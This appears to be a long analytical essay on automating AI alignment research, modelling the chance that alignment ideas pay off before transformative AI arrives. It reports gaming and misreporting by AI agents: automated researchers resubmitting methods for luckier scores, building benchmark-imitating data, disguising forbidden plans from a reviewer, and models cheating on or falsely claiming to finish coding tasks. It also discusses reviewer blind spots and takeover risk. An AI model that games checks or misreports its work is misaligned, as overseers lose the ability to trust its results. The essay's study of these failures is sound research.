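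Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Wen and colleagues (2026) as a sign that agents like the AARs are prone to cheating, so they had another monitor read the record of every attempt. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AAR submitted the same method again to get a luckier score. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cheating.

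### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The AARs found a method that scored higher than the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

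The comparison favors the AARs, because they could run their ideas, look at the results and improve them many times, while the human researchers could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test for damage to general capability. On the other four, the AARs took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. The AARs' final result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck in the scoring raises it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

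The experiment therefore gives no value for *a*. The AARs needed about as much time to pass the best human idea as the researchers had for writing one. To measure a speed-up, someone would have to give a human team the same computers and benchmarks and time how long it took to reach the AARs' score. The speed-up could be large. A researcher who tested two methods a day would need 15 working weeks to run 150 tests, compared with two days at most for the AARs. But a good researcher would choose methods more carefully and might need far fewer tests.

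The cost advantage is clearer. An AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five AARs working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. The AAR costs exclude the GPUs and the agents that surveyed the literature. Cheap labour lets a company test many more methods, but it shortens the lag only if a shortage of people to run tests was causing it.

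### How original the agents' methods were

Most of the 1,601 methods the AARs produced were variations on an approach already common in the literature, so that count overstates the number of new alignment ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on better answers it had generated itself, and for power seeking, 95 percent trained it on preferences between answers. The variety of methods stayed about the same or fell slightly during a run while the scores kept rising.

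Chen and colleagues also tested whether human guidance helped. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the AARs choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. But the AARs in both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the share of the gap that the AARs closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Removing the forum where AARs read each other's results lowered it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two scores before removal differ by six points, so chance could explain much of either drop.

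AARs can produce more original methods if asked to. In two extra runs, they could test a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The more novel method did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking but worse in the audit for sycophancy. A language model's novelty score is weak evidence that an idea is new, and two runs are too few to tell whether novelty usually helps.

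### A trial on a nearly finished Claude model

Small models are easier to correct than the ones companies release, so Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to correct. The early version had received some initial training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, the AAR tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training.

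The winning set contained about 2,400 examples. Published training recipes for open models have used about 300,000 to 1.4 million comparisons between answers, or 125 to 580 times as many. A company would save a great deal if it could replace most of its alignment training with a set that small.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller one. The published recipes aim at general helpfulness and many other kinds of behaviour, while the AAR worked on ten failures. The AAR also chose its best data with the same audit that produced the 65 percent, so some of that score may reflect fitting the audit. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through the long reinforcement learning that a leading model also receives, which can change the model's behaviour again.

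The result also wasn't a new alignment idea, because the AAR was only allowed to write training data, not to invent a training method. The released model went through Anthropic's own training, so the trial doesn't count as a payoff. But it suggests that AI systems could soon take over some of the routine work of applying a known method to a new model. That stage was slow for human feedback but has taken only months for most later methods.

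### Errors that reviewers don't notice

The AARs had the advantage of working on tasks where a benchmark could measure whether a method worked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that much of alignment research has no such test. They argue that even without sabotage, AI agents that are trying to do good work could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe.

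Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task "crisp" if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. A "fuzzy" task has no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people recognise a good answer when they see it. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong. For most of the 19th century, for instance, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, although no evidence supported it.

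Two such tasks are central to judging whether an advanced AI system is safe. Researchers can't put the system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to test something else and judge how much they can infer from the result. They also have to combine many such results into one estimate of risk, which requires knowing how far the tests share the same weaknesses. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if the tests are independent, but one time in ten if they share a flaw that makes them always fail together. Somebody who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate the chance of missing the model by a factor of 100, even if the 10 percent figure is right for each test.

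People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more research than anyone can check. Their arguments may later become too difficult for people to follow.

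AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 percent of cases. Reviewers can still catch most of these errors, and in other sciences later experiments would expose those they miss. Alignment researchers may not have that safeguard, because the first clear sign of an error could be a dangerous model in use.

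The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't refute this argument, because the researchers deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure. They cite the same paper to explain why their results may not extend to open-ended research. The AARs belong to what Bowkis and colleagues describe as an early stage of automation, in which people still choose the goals and interpret the results.

But the argument is mainly about proving that a superintelligent system is safe, which is much harder than making safety measures somewhat more efficient. Researchers could see that the second version of Anthropic's classifiers used less compute than the first without solving the problem of combining evidence. Undetected errors matter less for an idea of that kind than for debate or recursive reward modelling, which are meant to supervise systems that people can't judge. Bowkis and colleagues, who include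 Geoffrey Irving, an early advocate of debate, doubt that either method in its current form can deal with evidence whose errors are linked.

Undetected errors also affect how to count AI-generated ideas. If AI agents double the number of ideas that seem to work but half of those turn out to be mistaken, the number of useful ideas hasn't changed. Researchers would also need extra time to find out which ideas are mistaken.

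### Estimating the speed ratio

AI already greatly speeds up part of the work on alignment failures that a benchmark can measure. Capabilities research may gain at least as much, because the cycle of proposing a method, training a model and scoring it works just as well when the benchmark measures mathematics or programming. Capabilities researchers also still get clearer feedback, since a low score on a deception benchmark is only indirect evidence that a model will be honest in use.

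Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities as the remaining failures become harder to observe. Their automated alignment researchers (AARs) could test a method in half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took a day, 150 tests would take five AARs a month instead of two days.

There is much less evidence about new concepts. AI can help develop them by writing code, finding earlier papers and running experiments, so *a* is probably above 1. However, Chen and colleagues say it is hard to measure success at supervising tasks that people can't judge and at eliciting latent knowledge. Most of the long-pending ideas address these two problems, and an agent that improves benchmark scores can't do much for an idea that has no benchmark.

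A rough calculation shows how much depends on the mix of the two kinds of work. Suppose that AI makes the measurable part of the lag ten times as fast and doesn't shorten the rest. If the measurable part makes up a share s of the original lag, then

a = 1 / (1 − s + s/10)

The table combines this with three values of b taken from METR's range. The tenfold figure and the shares are illustrative.

| Measurable share of the lag | Speed-up of alignment research (a) | r if b is 1.2 | r if b is 1.7 | r if b is 2.6 |
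|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With b at 1.7, alignment research keeps pace if AI can speed up about 46 percent of the lag tenfold. Even if the measurable part took no time at all, it would have to make up at least 41 percent of the lag. Improving and applying a method that already works, as with the classifiers, could plausibly meet that condition. A proposal like debate probably doesn't, since most of its lag so far has gone into finding out whether and how it works. So r may well be below 1 for ideas like the classifiers and above 1 for ideas like debate, but nobody has measured it for either.

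The table may also make b look too important. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks at one company, while a milestone such as TED-AI requires skill at every kind of task. If AI helps less with the messier parts of capabilities research, the deadline approaches more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. The forecasts revised after METR's report also already take b into account.

Companies can also change the ratio deliberately. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research can use the model immediately. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading company. If b doubled over a year, a 14-day wait would lower b, and therefore r, by about 3 percent at any given time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lower them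 by 11 to 16 percent.

That assumes companies keep the two kinds of research apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that outsiders can't verify the wait. The two are also hard to separate because some methods, such as human feedback, serve both purposes.

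## Whether an idea unfinished at the deadline can still pay off

The model counts an idea that is unfinished at the deadline as a failure, even if it needed only one more month. That may be too strict. AI systems that reach the forecast milestones could do research at least as well as people, so they might finish some of the work people had started.

### Leaving unfinished work to AI researchers

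Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that unfinished research can still pay off if AI systems continue it, even if people alone would need decades to turn it into practical methods. His main example is agent foundations, the mostly mathematical study of how intelligent agents form goals and make decisions. Once AI systems can do alignment research, people can direct them only to ideas that someone has described clearly enough. Even a very incomplete theory could serve as a prompt, and the better people understand it, the better their instructions will be. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study.

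Nesov's defence of slow research applies even if everyone knows that AI will take over research in two years. The usual defence relies on the possibility that transformative AI will arrive late.

### Adding a second chance to the model

Let P be the chance that an idea pays off before the deadline, and q the chance that an idea still pending then pays off afterwards, in time to matter. Then:

chance of paying off in time to matter = P + (1 − P)q

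If P is 0.3, the chance rises to 0.37 when q is 0.1 and to 0.65 when q is 0.5. Both values of q are illustrative because nobody has measured q.

An idea unfinished at the deadline could still pay off, because people may keep some control for a while after AI reaches the milestone used as the deadline. If the deadline is instead the point of no return, q is zero.

The chance of finishing depends heavily on how long that extra period lasts. Suppose it lasts *v* years and AI makes the remaining work *a* times as fast. If the lag is memoryless with a mean of *m* years, the chance of finishing is 1 − e^(−*a*·*v*/*m*). With a mean lag of 6.8 years and a tenfold speed-up, the chance is 52 percent if the period lasts six months and 31 percent if it lasts three. With only a twofold speed-up, the chance is 14 percent for a six-month period. If some step takes at least six months however fast the AI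 is, the chance is zero in all three cases.

A second chance also makes it more likely that at least one new idea pays off. The table uses the earlier example, with one useful idea every ten years on average and a mean lag of three years. It assumes that each pending idea has an independent second chance.

| Years to the deadline | No second chance | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
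| 1 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| 20 | 82% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

The second chance matters most when the deadline is close, because most ideas proposed by then are still unfinished. If q is 1, the lag no longer matters, and the chance of a payoff is the chance that somebody proposes a useful idea before the deadline.

Second chances are unlikely to be independent, though, since they all depend on the same AI systems. If ten ideas are pending and each has a q of 0.1, the chance that at least one pays off is 65 percent if they are independent. If they all succeed or fail together, depending on whether people can trust the AI, the chance is only 10 percent.

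### Trust, direction and time

For an unfinished idea to pay off after the deadline, the AI systems must be trustworthy enough to work on it, somebody must direct them to it, and they must finish in time. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, q is about 0.5. If each has a 50 percent chance, q is about 0.13.

Several people who replied to Nesov doubted the first condition. One objected that the AI doing the research would itself be misaligned, and that safety research is already far behind capabilities research. If people need an idea to make their AI researchers trustworthy, they can't safely leave it to those researchers to finish. But Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks it is probably much easier to align an AI that matches top human researchers than to align a superintelligence. Less capable systems that people already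 trust could then finish an idea that only becomes necessary for superintelligence.

Nikola Jurkovic's reply concerns the second condition. AI agents will pursue an idea only if the people in charge choose it, or if those people defer to agents that choose it. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a line of research, people's work on it may be wasted. He therefore advises researchers to make their ideas credible to those companies, and to position themselves so that the companies might hire them to supervise agents. He would also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

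John Wentworth answered that company leaders would hardly matter, because no company has a large lead. If even one company keeps selling access to nearly its best models, he argued, outside researchers can use those models to work on any idea they like. They need the skill to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies with automated research would keep most of their computing power for themselves, leaving outsiders too slow to compete. Wentworth doubted that companies would stop selling access and that computing power limits alignment research at all.

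Thane Ruthenis thought companies might restrict their best models once the models became very useful for cyberattacks or for starting competing businesses. He also pointed out that a 90-day delay matters much more when progress is fast. If progress were ten times as fast, a six-week delay like the one before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview would leave outsiders the equivalent of more than a year behind at today's pace. Wentworth's answer therefore seems strongest for theoretical work that needs little computing, and weakest for ideas that people have to test on the newest models.

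The third condition depends partly on resources. Carlsmith warns that a company could have AI capable of excellent alignment research and still fail because it gave that research too little time, computing power or attention from its leaders. In another reply, David Manheim argues that superintelligence could take a long time to arrive even if an early form of general AI comes soon. That would leave more time to finish ideas needed only for superintelligence.

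The commenter Charbel-Raphaël accepted that half-finished work has some value but guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. That implies a q of about 0.1 for a theory that would almost certainly succeed with unlimited time but has almost no chance of succeeding before the deadline. Working on such a theory also takes time away from work on current systems. And if the theory is wrong, giving it to AI researchers could entrench the mistake.

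### Whether AI would have found the idea anyway

A high q doesn't by itself show that people should start work early. AI researchers might have proposed and finished the same idea without any human start. Write q₀ for the chance of that. The gain from starting before the deadline is then

P + (1 − P)q − q₀

With P at 0.3 and q at 0.5, the gain is 0.55 if q₀ is 0.1, but 0.2 if q₀ is 0.45. For the theories Nesov has in mind, P is close to zero, so the gain is roughly q − q₀. One person asked in a reply whether some ambitious ideas would need so much superintelligence to complete that the human contribution would be negligible. For those ideas, q and q₀ would be nearly equal.

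Experiments with automated researchers have had mixed results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents did much better when each received a different research direction. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting newer agents on human ideas, even when each agent got a different one. Neither experiment gave agents a theory that people had developed for years, which is the case that matters most for Nesov's argument.

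### Whether human and AI research add or multiply

The value of the work people do before the deadline also depends on how it combines with AI work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. In the additive model, solving a problem takes a fixed amount of work, no matter who does it. Suppose an idea needs 100 units of work and people do 5 of them before the deadline. If AI systems can do 1,000 units in the time that remains, the human work makes no difference. It decides the outcome only if the AI systems can do at least 95 units but fewer than 100.

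In the multiplicative model, people increasingly act as managers of AI researchers, and their ability to direct and judge the work limits progress. Suppose each unit of human understanding allows AI systems to do 20 units of useful research, and the idea needs 100. Then 3 units of understanding yield only 60 units of research, while 5 yield all 100. A small amount of early human work can therefore determine whether the idea succeeds.

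A commenter's experience fits the multiplicative model. Language models usually gave them a series of convincing wrong answers before a useful one, so they could get useful answers only on questions they could almost answer themselves. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also expects human direction to become more valuable as research gets easier to carry out. In March 2026, he predicted that AI would take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected that over the next 18 months AI would make people only about twice as productive at turning a vague concern into a precise question.

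On that view, q should be higher for an idea that only needs implementing than for one that nobody has yet stated precisely. But Africa admits there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI can do this kind of work. His forecast also covers a period in which people are still better at it. TED-AI would match top experts at formulating questions too, so human understanding would matter mainly for checking the answers.

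Doing more AI work may not produce proportionally more progress. *Does AI speed up research?* compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. It estimates that in March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms by as much as a professional could in about a week, but running an agent twice wouldn't produce two weeks' worth of progress. If pending ideas are like this, people should do the parts that AI can't do and leave the easier ones unfinished. A reply to Nesov similarly suggested starting with the hard part, including a way to verify that the approach works.

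According to a reply to the post on the two models, the main constraint will soon be how powerful an AI system people can safely use, rather than knowledge of a particular topic. Better oversight would then raise q for every pending idea, while studying one idea raises q only for that idea. A critic objected that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough to say when oversight has made a more powerful model equally safe. A defender replied that a safety team could at least judge whether one plan worries it as much as another. That judgment would be enough to compare two similar plans, but wouldn't show that either is safe.

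### Ideas whose success is hard to check

An idea finished by AI helps only if people can tell that it works. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. A company training an AI system to make money can start with virtual trades and move on to real ones, where a mistake has mostly financial or legal consequences. Alignment researchers can't get direct feedback safely in this way, because the final test would be to release a superintelligence that might be misaligned.

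An example shows how this lowers q. Suppose AI agents report that they have finished several ideas, and half of the reports are correct. Reviewers accept 95 percent of the correct reports. If the ideas are easy to check and reviewers accept only 10 percent of the mistaken reports, 90 percent of the reports they accept are correct. If the ideas are hard to check and they accept 60 percent of the mistaken reports, only 61 percent are correct. A cautious company might then use none of the ideas, including those that work, while a less cautious one would rely on some that don't.

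Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse when agents start inventing their own measures of success, because a flaw in a measure would affect all later research that uses it. To tell whether AI had completed debate or recursive reward modelling correctly, people might also need the very help those methods are meant to provide.

Their chances could still improve. Carlsmith counts the early papers on both as conceptual research, but notes that more capable models have made some conceptual questions testable. One reader who commented on the Security Institute note was encouraged that AI has so far improved rapidly but continuously, with small gaps between models. If that continues, researchers should learn more about each generation of models from tests on the one before.

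Ideas that are hard to check probably also take longer to pay off, so they will make up a large share of those unfinished at the deadline. Suppose half of all useful ideas are easy to check, with a P of 0.8 and a q of 0.5, and the other half are hard to check, with a P of 0.2 and a q of 0.1. Four fifths of the unfinished ideas are then hard to check, and the average q among the unfinished ones is 0.18. This makes the overall chance 59 percent, whereas using the average q over all ideas, 0.3, would give 65 percent.

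### Evidence that would help to estimate q

The most direct test is one that Bowkis and colleagues propose for measuring what agents can do. Researchers would give an AI agent the notes, documents and code from a completed project and compare how well it continues the project with how well people do. The project's result should date from after the agent's training data ends, so that the agent can't remember it.

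With a small change, the same test could measure how much a human start helps. Some agents would get the notes from halfway through the project, and others would get only the original question. If both groups finished equally often, q₀ would be close to q and the early human work would have added little. Researchers would have to test projects with clear results separately from conceptual ones, since success on the first kind is weak evidence of success on the second.

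A method that works in a small experiment may also fail on a released model. When Wen and colleagues applied one of their agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected that they had applied the method poorly, not that it could never work at that scale. A stronger sign of a high q would be AI agents turning one of the long-pending ideas, such as debate, into a method that demonstrably reduces the resources needed to align a released model.

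## The resulting probabilities and what they depend on most

An alignment idea proposed today pays off in time if its lag is shorter than the time left before the deadline. The chance of that depends on how long such ideas usually take, how much time remains, and whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up general progress. The first estimates below use round numbers to show how these inputs combine. The later ones use the lag fitted to past ideas, which makes them more realistic. None of the estimates include a second chance after the deadline.

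### An idea proposed today

Suppose, for illustration, that the median lag is three years and the median time left is 1.5, 6 or 24 years. The three times left are close to, in order, the AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI, the July 2026 Metaculus forecast for a general AI system, and the expert panel's median of 2050.

Suppose also that the lag and the time left both follow lognormal distributions, and that the natural logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.8. With a median lag of three years, about two thirds of lags would then fall between 1.3 and 6.7 years.

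The idea pays off in time if the logarithm of the time left is larger than the logarithm of the lag. Both logarithms follow bell curves, so their difference does too. It is centred on the logarithm of the ratio of the two medians, and its spread is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.13. The speed ratio r multiplies the lag, because only the relative speed of the two kinds of research affects which finishes first. Writing M₅₀ for the median time left and m₅₀ for the median lag:

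chance of paying off in time = Φ(ln(M₅₀ / (r × m₅₀)) / 1.13)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With six years left, a three-year lag and a ratio of 1, x is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69) divided by 1.13, which is 0.61, so Φ(x) is 73 percent.

| Median time left | Speed ratio 0.5 | Speed ratio 1 | Speed ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 50% | 27% | 11% |
| 6 years | 89% | 73% | 50% |
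| 24 years | 99% | 97% | 89% |

Several values appear twice because quadrupling the time left exactly offsets quadrupling the speed ratio. The chance is 50 percent when the median time left equals the median lag multiplied by the speed ratio.

Recent forecasts usually include AI's effect on general progress already, so the right ratio for them is 1/a. A ratio of 0.5 then means that alignment research doubles in speed. For the ratio to be 2, alignment research would have to slow to half its old pace, which seems unlikely unless companies take computing power away from it.

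### How much the shape of the curves matters

The spread of 0.8 is an assumption. With the same medians and a speed ratio of 1, the chances are 33, 67 and 89 percent if both waits are exponential, compared with 27, 73 and 97 percent if both are lognormal. The exponential figures come from the formula M/(M + m), which works with medians because the medians of two exponential distributions have the same ratio as their means. *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) notes that engineers use the same result to calculate how often a part's strength falls short of the stress on it.

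The chances under the exponential model are closer to 50 percent because exponentially distributed waits vary more. The standard deviation of their natural logarithm is about 1.28, so very early and very late deadlines are both more common, as are very short and very long lags.

Real forecasts also vary more than the lognormal grid assumes. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a 25 percent chance by March 2028 and a 75 percent chance by October 2036. Those quartiles imply a spread of about 1.4. If the deadline has that spread and the lag keeps its spread of 0.8, all three chances come within about a percentage point of the exponential ones.

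The spread also seems fairly stable. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) showed a median of July 2032 and quartiles of November 2027 and December 2041, which again imply a spread of a little over 1.4. The median later moved by almost two years, but the forecasters' uncertainty relative to the time left hardly changed.

Neither curve accounts for the chance that the deadline has already passed. In late October, Metaculus's lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, so forecasters gave about a 25 percent chance that this milestone had already been reached. If that milestone is the deadline, no new idea can have more than about a 75 percent chance of paying off in time, however short its lag.

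### Ideas proposed later

An idea proposed three years from now can pay off in time only if the deadline has not passed by then. With exponential deadlines, the chance that it has not passed is 25 percent for a median deadline of 1.5 years, 71 percent for 6 years and 92 percent for 24 years. In that case, the idea has the same chance of paying off in time as one proposed today, so multiplying that chance by the chance that the deadline has not passed gives the idea's overall chance as seen from now. The table again uses a median lag of three years and a speed ratio of 1.

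| Median time left | Exponential, proposed now | Exponential, proposed in 3 years | Lognormal, proposed now | Lognormal, proposed in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 33% | 8% | 27% | 5% |
| 6 years | 67% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| 24 years | 89% | 82% | 97% | 93% |

If the time until transformative AI is exponentially distributed, each delay equal to the median time left halves an idea's chance of paying off before then. A three-year delay therefore cuts that chance by three quarters under the short forecast, which has a median of 1.5 years, and by about a twelfth under the long forecast.

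The lognormal curve gives different results from the exponential because it isn't memoryless. With a median of six years, it gives an 81 percent chance that the deadline is still ahead in three years, compared with 71 percent for the exponential. But the expected remaining time is then shorter, so the idea's chance of beating a deadline that is still ahead is 59 percent instead of 67. These two differences cancel almost exactly. They don't cancel under the short forecast, because a lognormal curve with a spread of 0.8 makes it less likely that a deadline expected in 1.5 years is still ahead after three.

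### With the lag fitted to past ideas

The lag fitted to past alignment ideas has a mean of 6.8 years, or a median of 4.7 years on an exponential curve. The next table uses exponential curves for both the lag and the deadline, because ten ideas provide too little data for Cox-style corrections or more complex curves.

| Median time left | Speed ratio 0.5 | Speed ratio 1 | Speed ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
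| 1.5 years | 39% | 24% | 14% |
| 6 years | 72% | 56% | 39% |
| 24 years | 91% | 84% | 72% |

With a speed ratio of 1, an idea proposed three years from now has a 6, 40 or 77 percent chance of paying off before transformative AI, as seen from today.

The record of past ideas is too short for these figures to be precise. The 95 percent interval for the mean lag runs from about 3 to 19 years. At a ratio of 1, the chance therefore ranges from 10 to 41 percent under the short forecast, 31 to 74 percent under the middle one, and 65 to 92 percent under the long one.

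The exponential curve also fits the record badly, because the ideas seem to fall into two groups. If 40 percent of useful ideas have a mean lag of about two months and the rest a mean lag of 20 years, the chances at a ratio of 1 are 43, 57 and 78 percent under the three forecasts. These chances depend less on the time left than those from the exponential curve, because the quick ideas nearly always pay off in time and the slow ones often don't, even under the middle forecast.

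For a particular idea, knowing its group helps more than refining the average. An idea with a working demonstration would have a 93 percent chance under the short forecast, while a proposal that somebody still has to make work would have a 10 percent chance. Under the middle forecast, the chances would be 98 and 30 percent. The figures for quick ideas are probably too high, because the record contains only the successful ones.

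The two curves differ most if the deadline is less than a year or so away. Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland as "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and reports that Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. If the deadline is 12 months away, a new idea has a 14 percent chance of paying off in time under the exponential curve and a 43 percent chance under the two-group curve. At three months, the chances are 4 and 32 percent.

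### The chance of at least one payoff

The chance that at least one new idea pays off also depends on λ, the number of useful ideas people propose each year. The table counts only ideas nobody has proposed yet, uses the fitted lag and a speed ratio of 1, and averages over all possible deadlines.

| Useful ideas per year (λ) | 1.5 years left | 6 years left | 24 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 22% |
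| 0.1 | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 48% | 82% |
| 1 | 27% | 67% | 90% |

Past ideas suggest a λ towards the high end of the table, but how high depends on the same judgement calls as the lag. The illustrative count of ten ideas in the 11.3 years since mid-2015 gives these results:

| How to treat the ten ideas | λ | Mean lag | 1.5 years left | 6 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten will eventually pay off | 0.88 | 6.8 years | 25% | 66% |
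| The four pending ideas never will | 0.53 | 1.7 years | 33% | 72% |
| All ten will, but the three finished ideas without cost figures are still pending | 0.88 | 15 years | 16% | 56% |

The three treatments differ less than their lags suggest, because each uses the same assumption for λ as for the lag. But the table also assumes that the next few years will be as productive as the last eleven and that ideas succeed or fail independently of one another.

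### Which inputs matter most

For a single idea proposed today, the inputs matter equally when changed by the same factor. Halving the lag has the same effect as doubling the time left or halving the speed ratio. With exponential curves, each change raises a 50 percent chance to 67 percent. The most important input is therefore the one that is uncertain by the largest factor.

The comparison below changes one input at a time, starting from the fitted lag, a median of six years left (mean 8.7), a speed ratio of 1 and a λ of 0.1.

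| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest | Chance for a single idea | Chance of at least one payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time left | 1.6 to 47 years | 29 | 19% to 87% | 3% to 74% |
| Speed ratio | 2.1 to 0.3 | 7 | 38% to 81% | 12% to 63% |
| Mean lag | 19 to 3.1 years | 6 | 31% to 74% | 18% to 35% |
| Useful ideas per year | 0.01 to 1 | 100 | No effect | 4.5% to 67% |

The ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty. The range for the lag is a statistical interval estimated from ten ideas, and the range for the speed ratio depends partly on illustrative values for the share of the work that AI can speed up. The range for the time left is the gap between forecasts of when different milestones will be reached. Even so, the time left is clearly the largest source of uncertainty for a single idea.

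That ranking changes for someone who already accepts one of the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI gives a mean time left of 1.1 to 2.6 years, which puts a single idea's chance between only 14 and 28 percent. If the mean time left is 1.6 years, uncertainty about the lag puts the chance anywhere from 8 to 34 percent. A 1.2- to 3.6-fold speed-up in alignment research would put it between 22 and 46 percent, since that forecast already includes faster general progress.

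The time left affects the chance of at least one payoff through both the number of ideas people propose and how many of those finish. The expected number of payoffs is λM²/(M + m). In the middle case, 10 percent more time raises this number by about 15 percent, a 10 percent higher λ raises it by 10 percent, and a 10 percent shorter lag raises it by only 5 percent. The table assumes that AI speeds up both the discovery of ideas and their development, and under that assumption the speed ratio matters as much as the time left.

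λ has a smaller effect per percentage point than the time left, but it can matter about as much because nobody knows its value to within a factor of ten. The lag ranks last, although past cases provide more evidence about it than about any other input.

The time left also changes faster than any other input. Lifland, for example, moved the forecast for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. If SAR is the deadline and both dates mean the middle of the year, that change lowers a new idea's chance of paying off, calculated with the fitted lag, from 45 to 12 percent. On Metaculus, the median wait for a general AI system fell from 6.2 to 4.0 years between July and October, which lowers the chance from 57 to 46 percent.

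Small changes in the evidence can move such forecasts back again. Lifland and colleagues' model gave an earlier date for SAR when they matched it only to METR's estimate for November than when they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Estimates of the lag will change more slowly, because they can improve only as more ideas pay off.

### How a small chance of a late deadline can dominate

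Suppose that someone gives the short forecast a 90 percent chance and the long one 10 percent. With the fitted lag, a speed ratio of 1 and a λ of 0.1, the contributions of the two forecasts are:

| Result | From the short forecast | From the long forecast | Total | Share from the long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An idea proposed today pays off | 21.7% | 8.4% | 30% | 28% |
| An idea proposed in 3 years pays off | 5.4% | 7.7% | 13% | 59% |
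| At least one new idea pays off | 4.2% | 6.7% | 11% | 61% |
| Expected number of payoffs | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 86% |

Ideas that nobody has proposed yet need time to appear and then mature, so most of their chance of paying off comes from the 10 percent probability that transformative AI arrives late. Lowering that probability to 5 percent would reduce the chance of at least one payoff from 11 to 8 percent. An existing idea has a fair chance under either the early or the late forecast, so most of its chance comes from the early one, which is more likely.

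The 11 percent total can therefore mislead someone who wants protection against an early deadline, because the chance of at least one payoff is about 5 percent if the short forecast is right. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. By that standard, searching for new ideas is a reasonable part of a plan but a poor substitute for measures that would work next year.

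The expected number of payoffs depends even more on very late dates. A lognormal curve with the median and spread of the October Metaculus forecast has a mean of about 11 years, compared with 6 for an exponential curve with the same median. With the fitted lag, a single idea has a 49 percent chance of paying off under the lognormal and 46 percent under the exponential. With a λ of 0.1, the chance of at least one payoff is 26 percent under the lognormal and 19 percent under the exponential. The expected number of payoffs differs more, at 0.80 under the lognormal and 0.27 under the exponential, and about 90 percent of the 0.80 comes from the latest quarter of deadlines.

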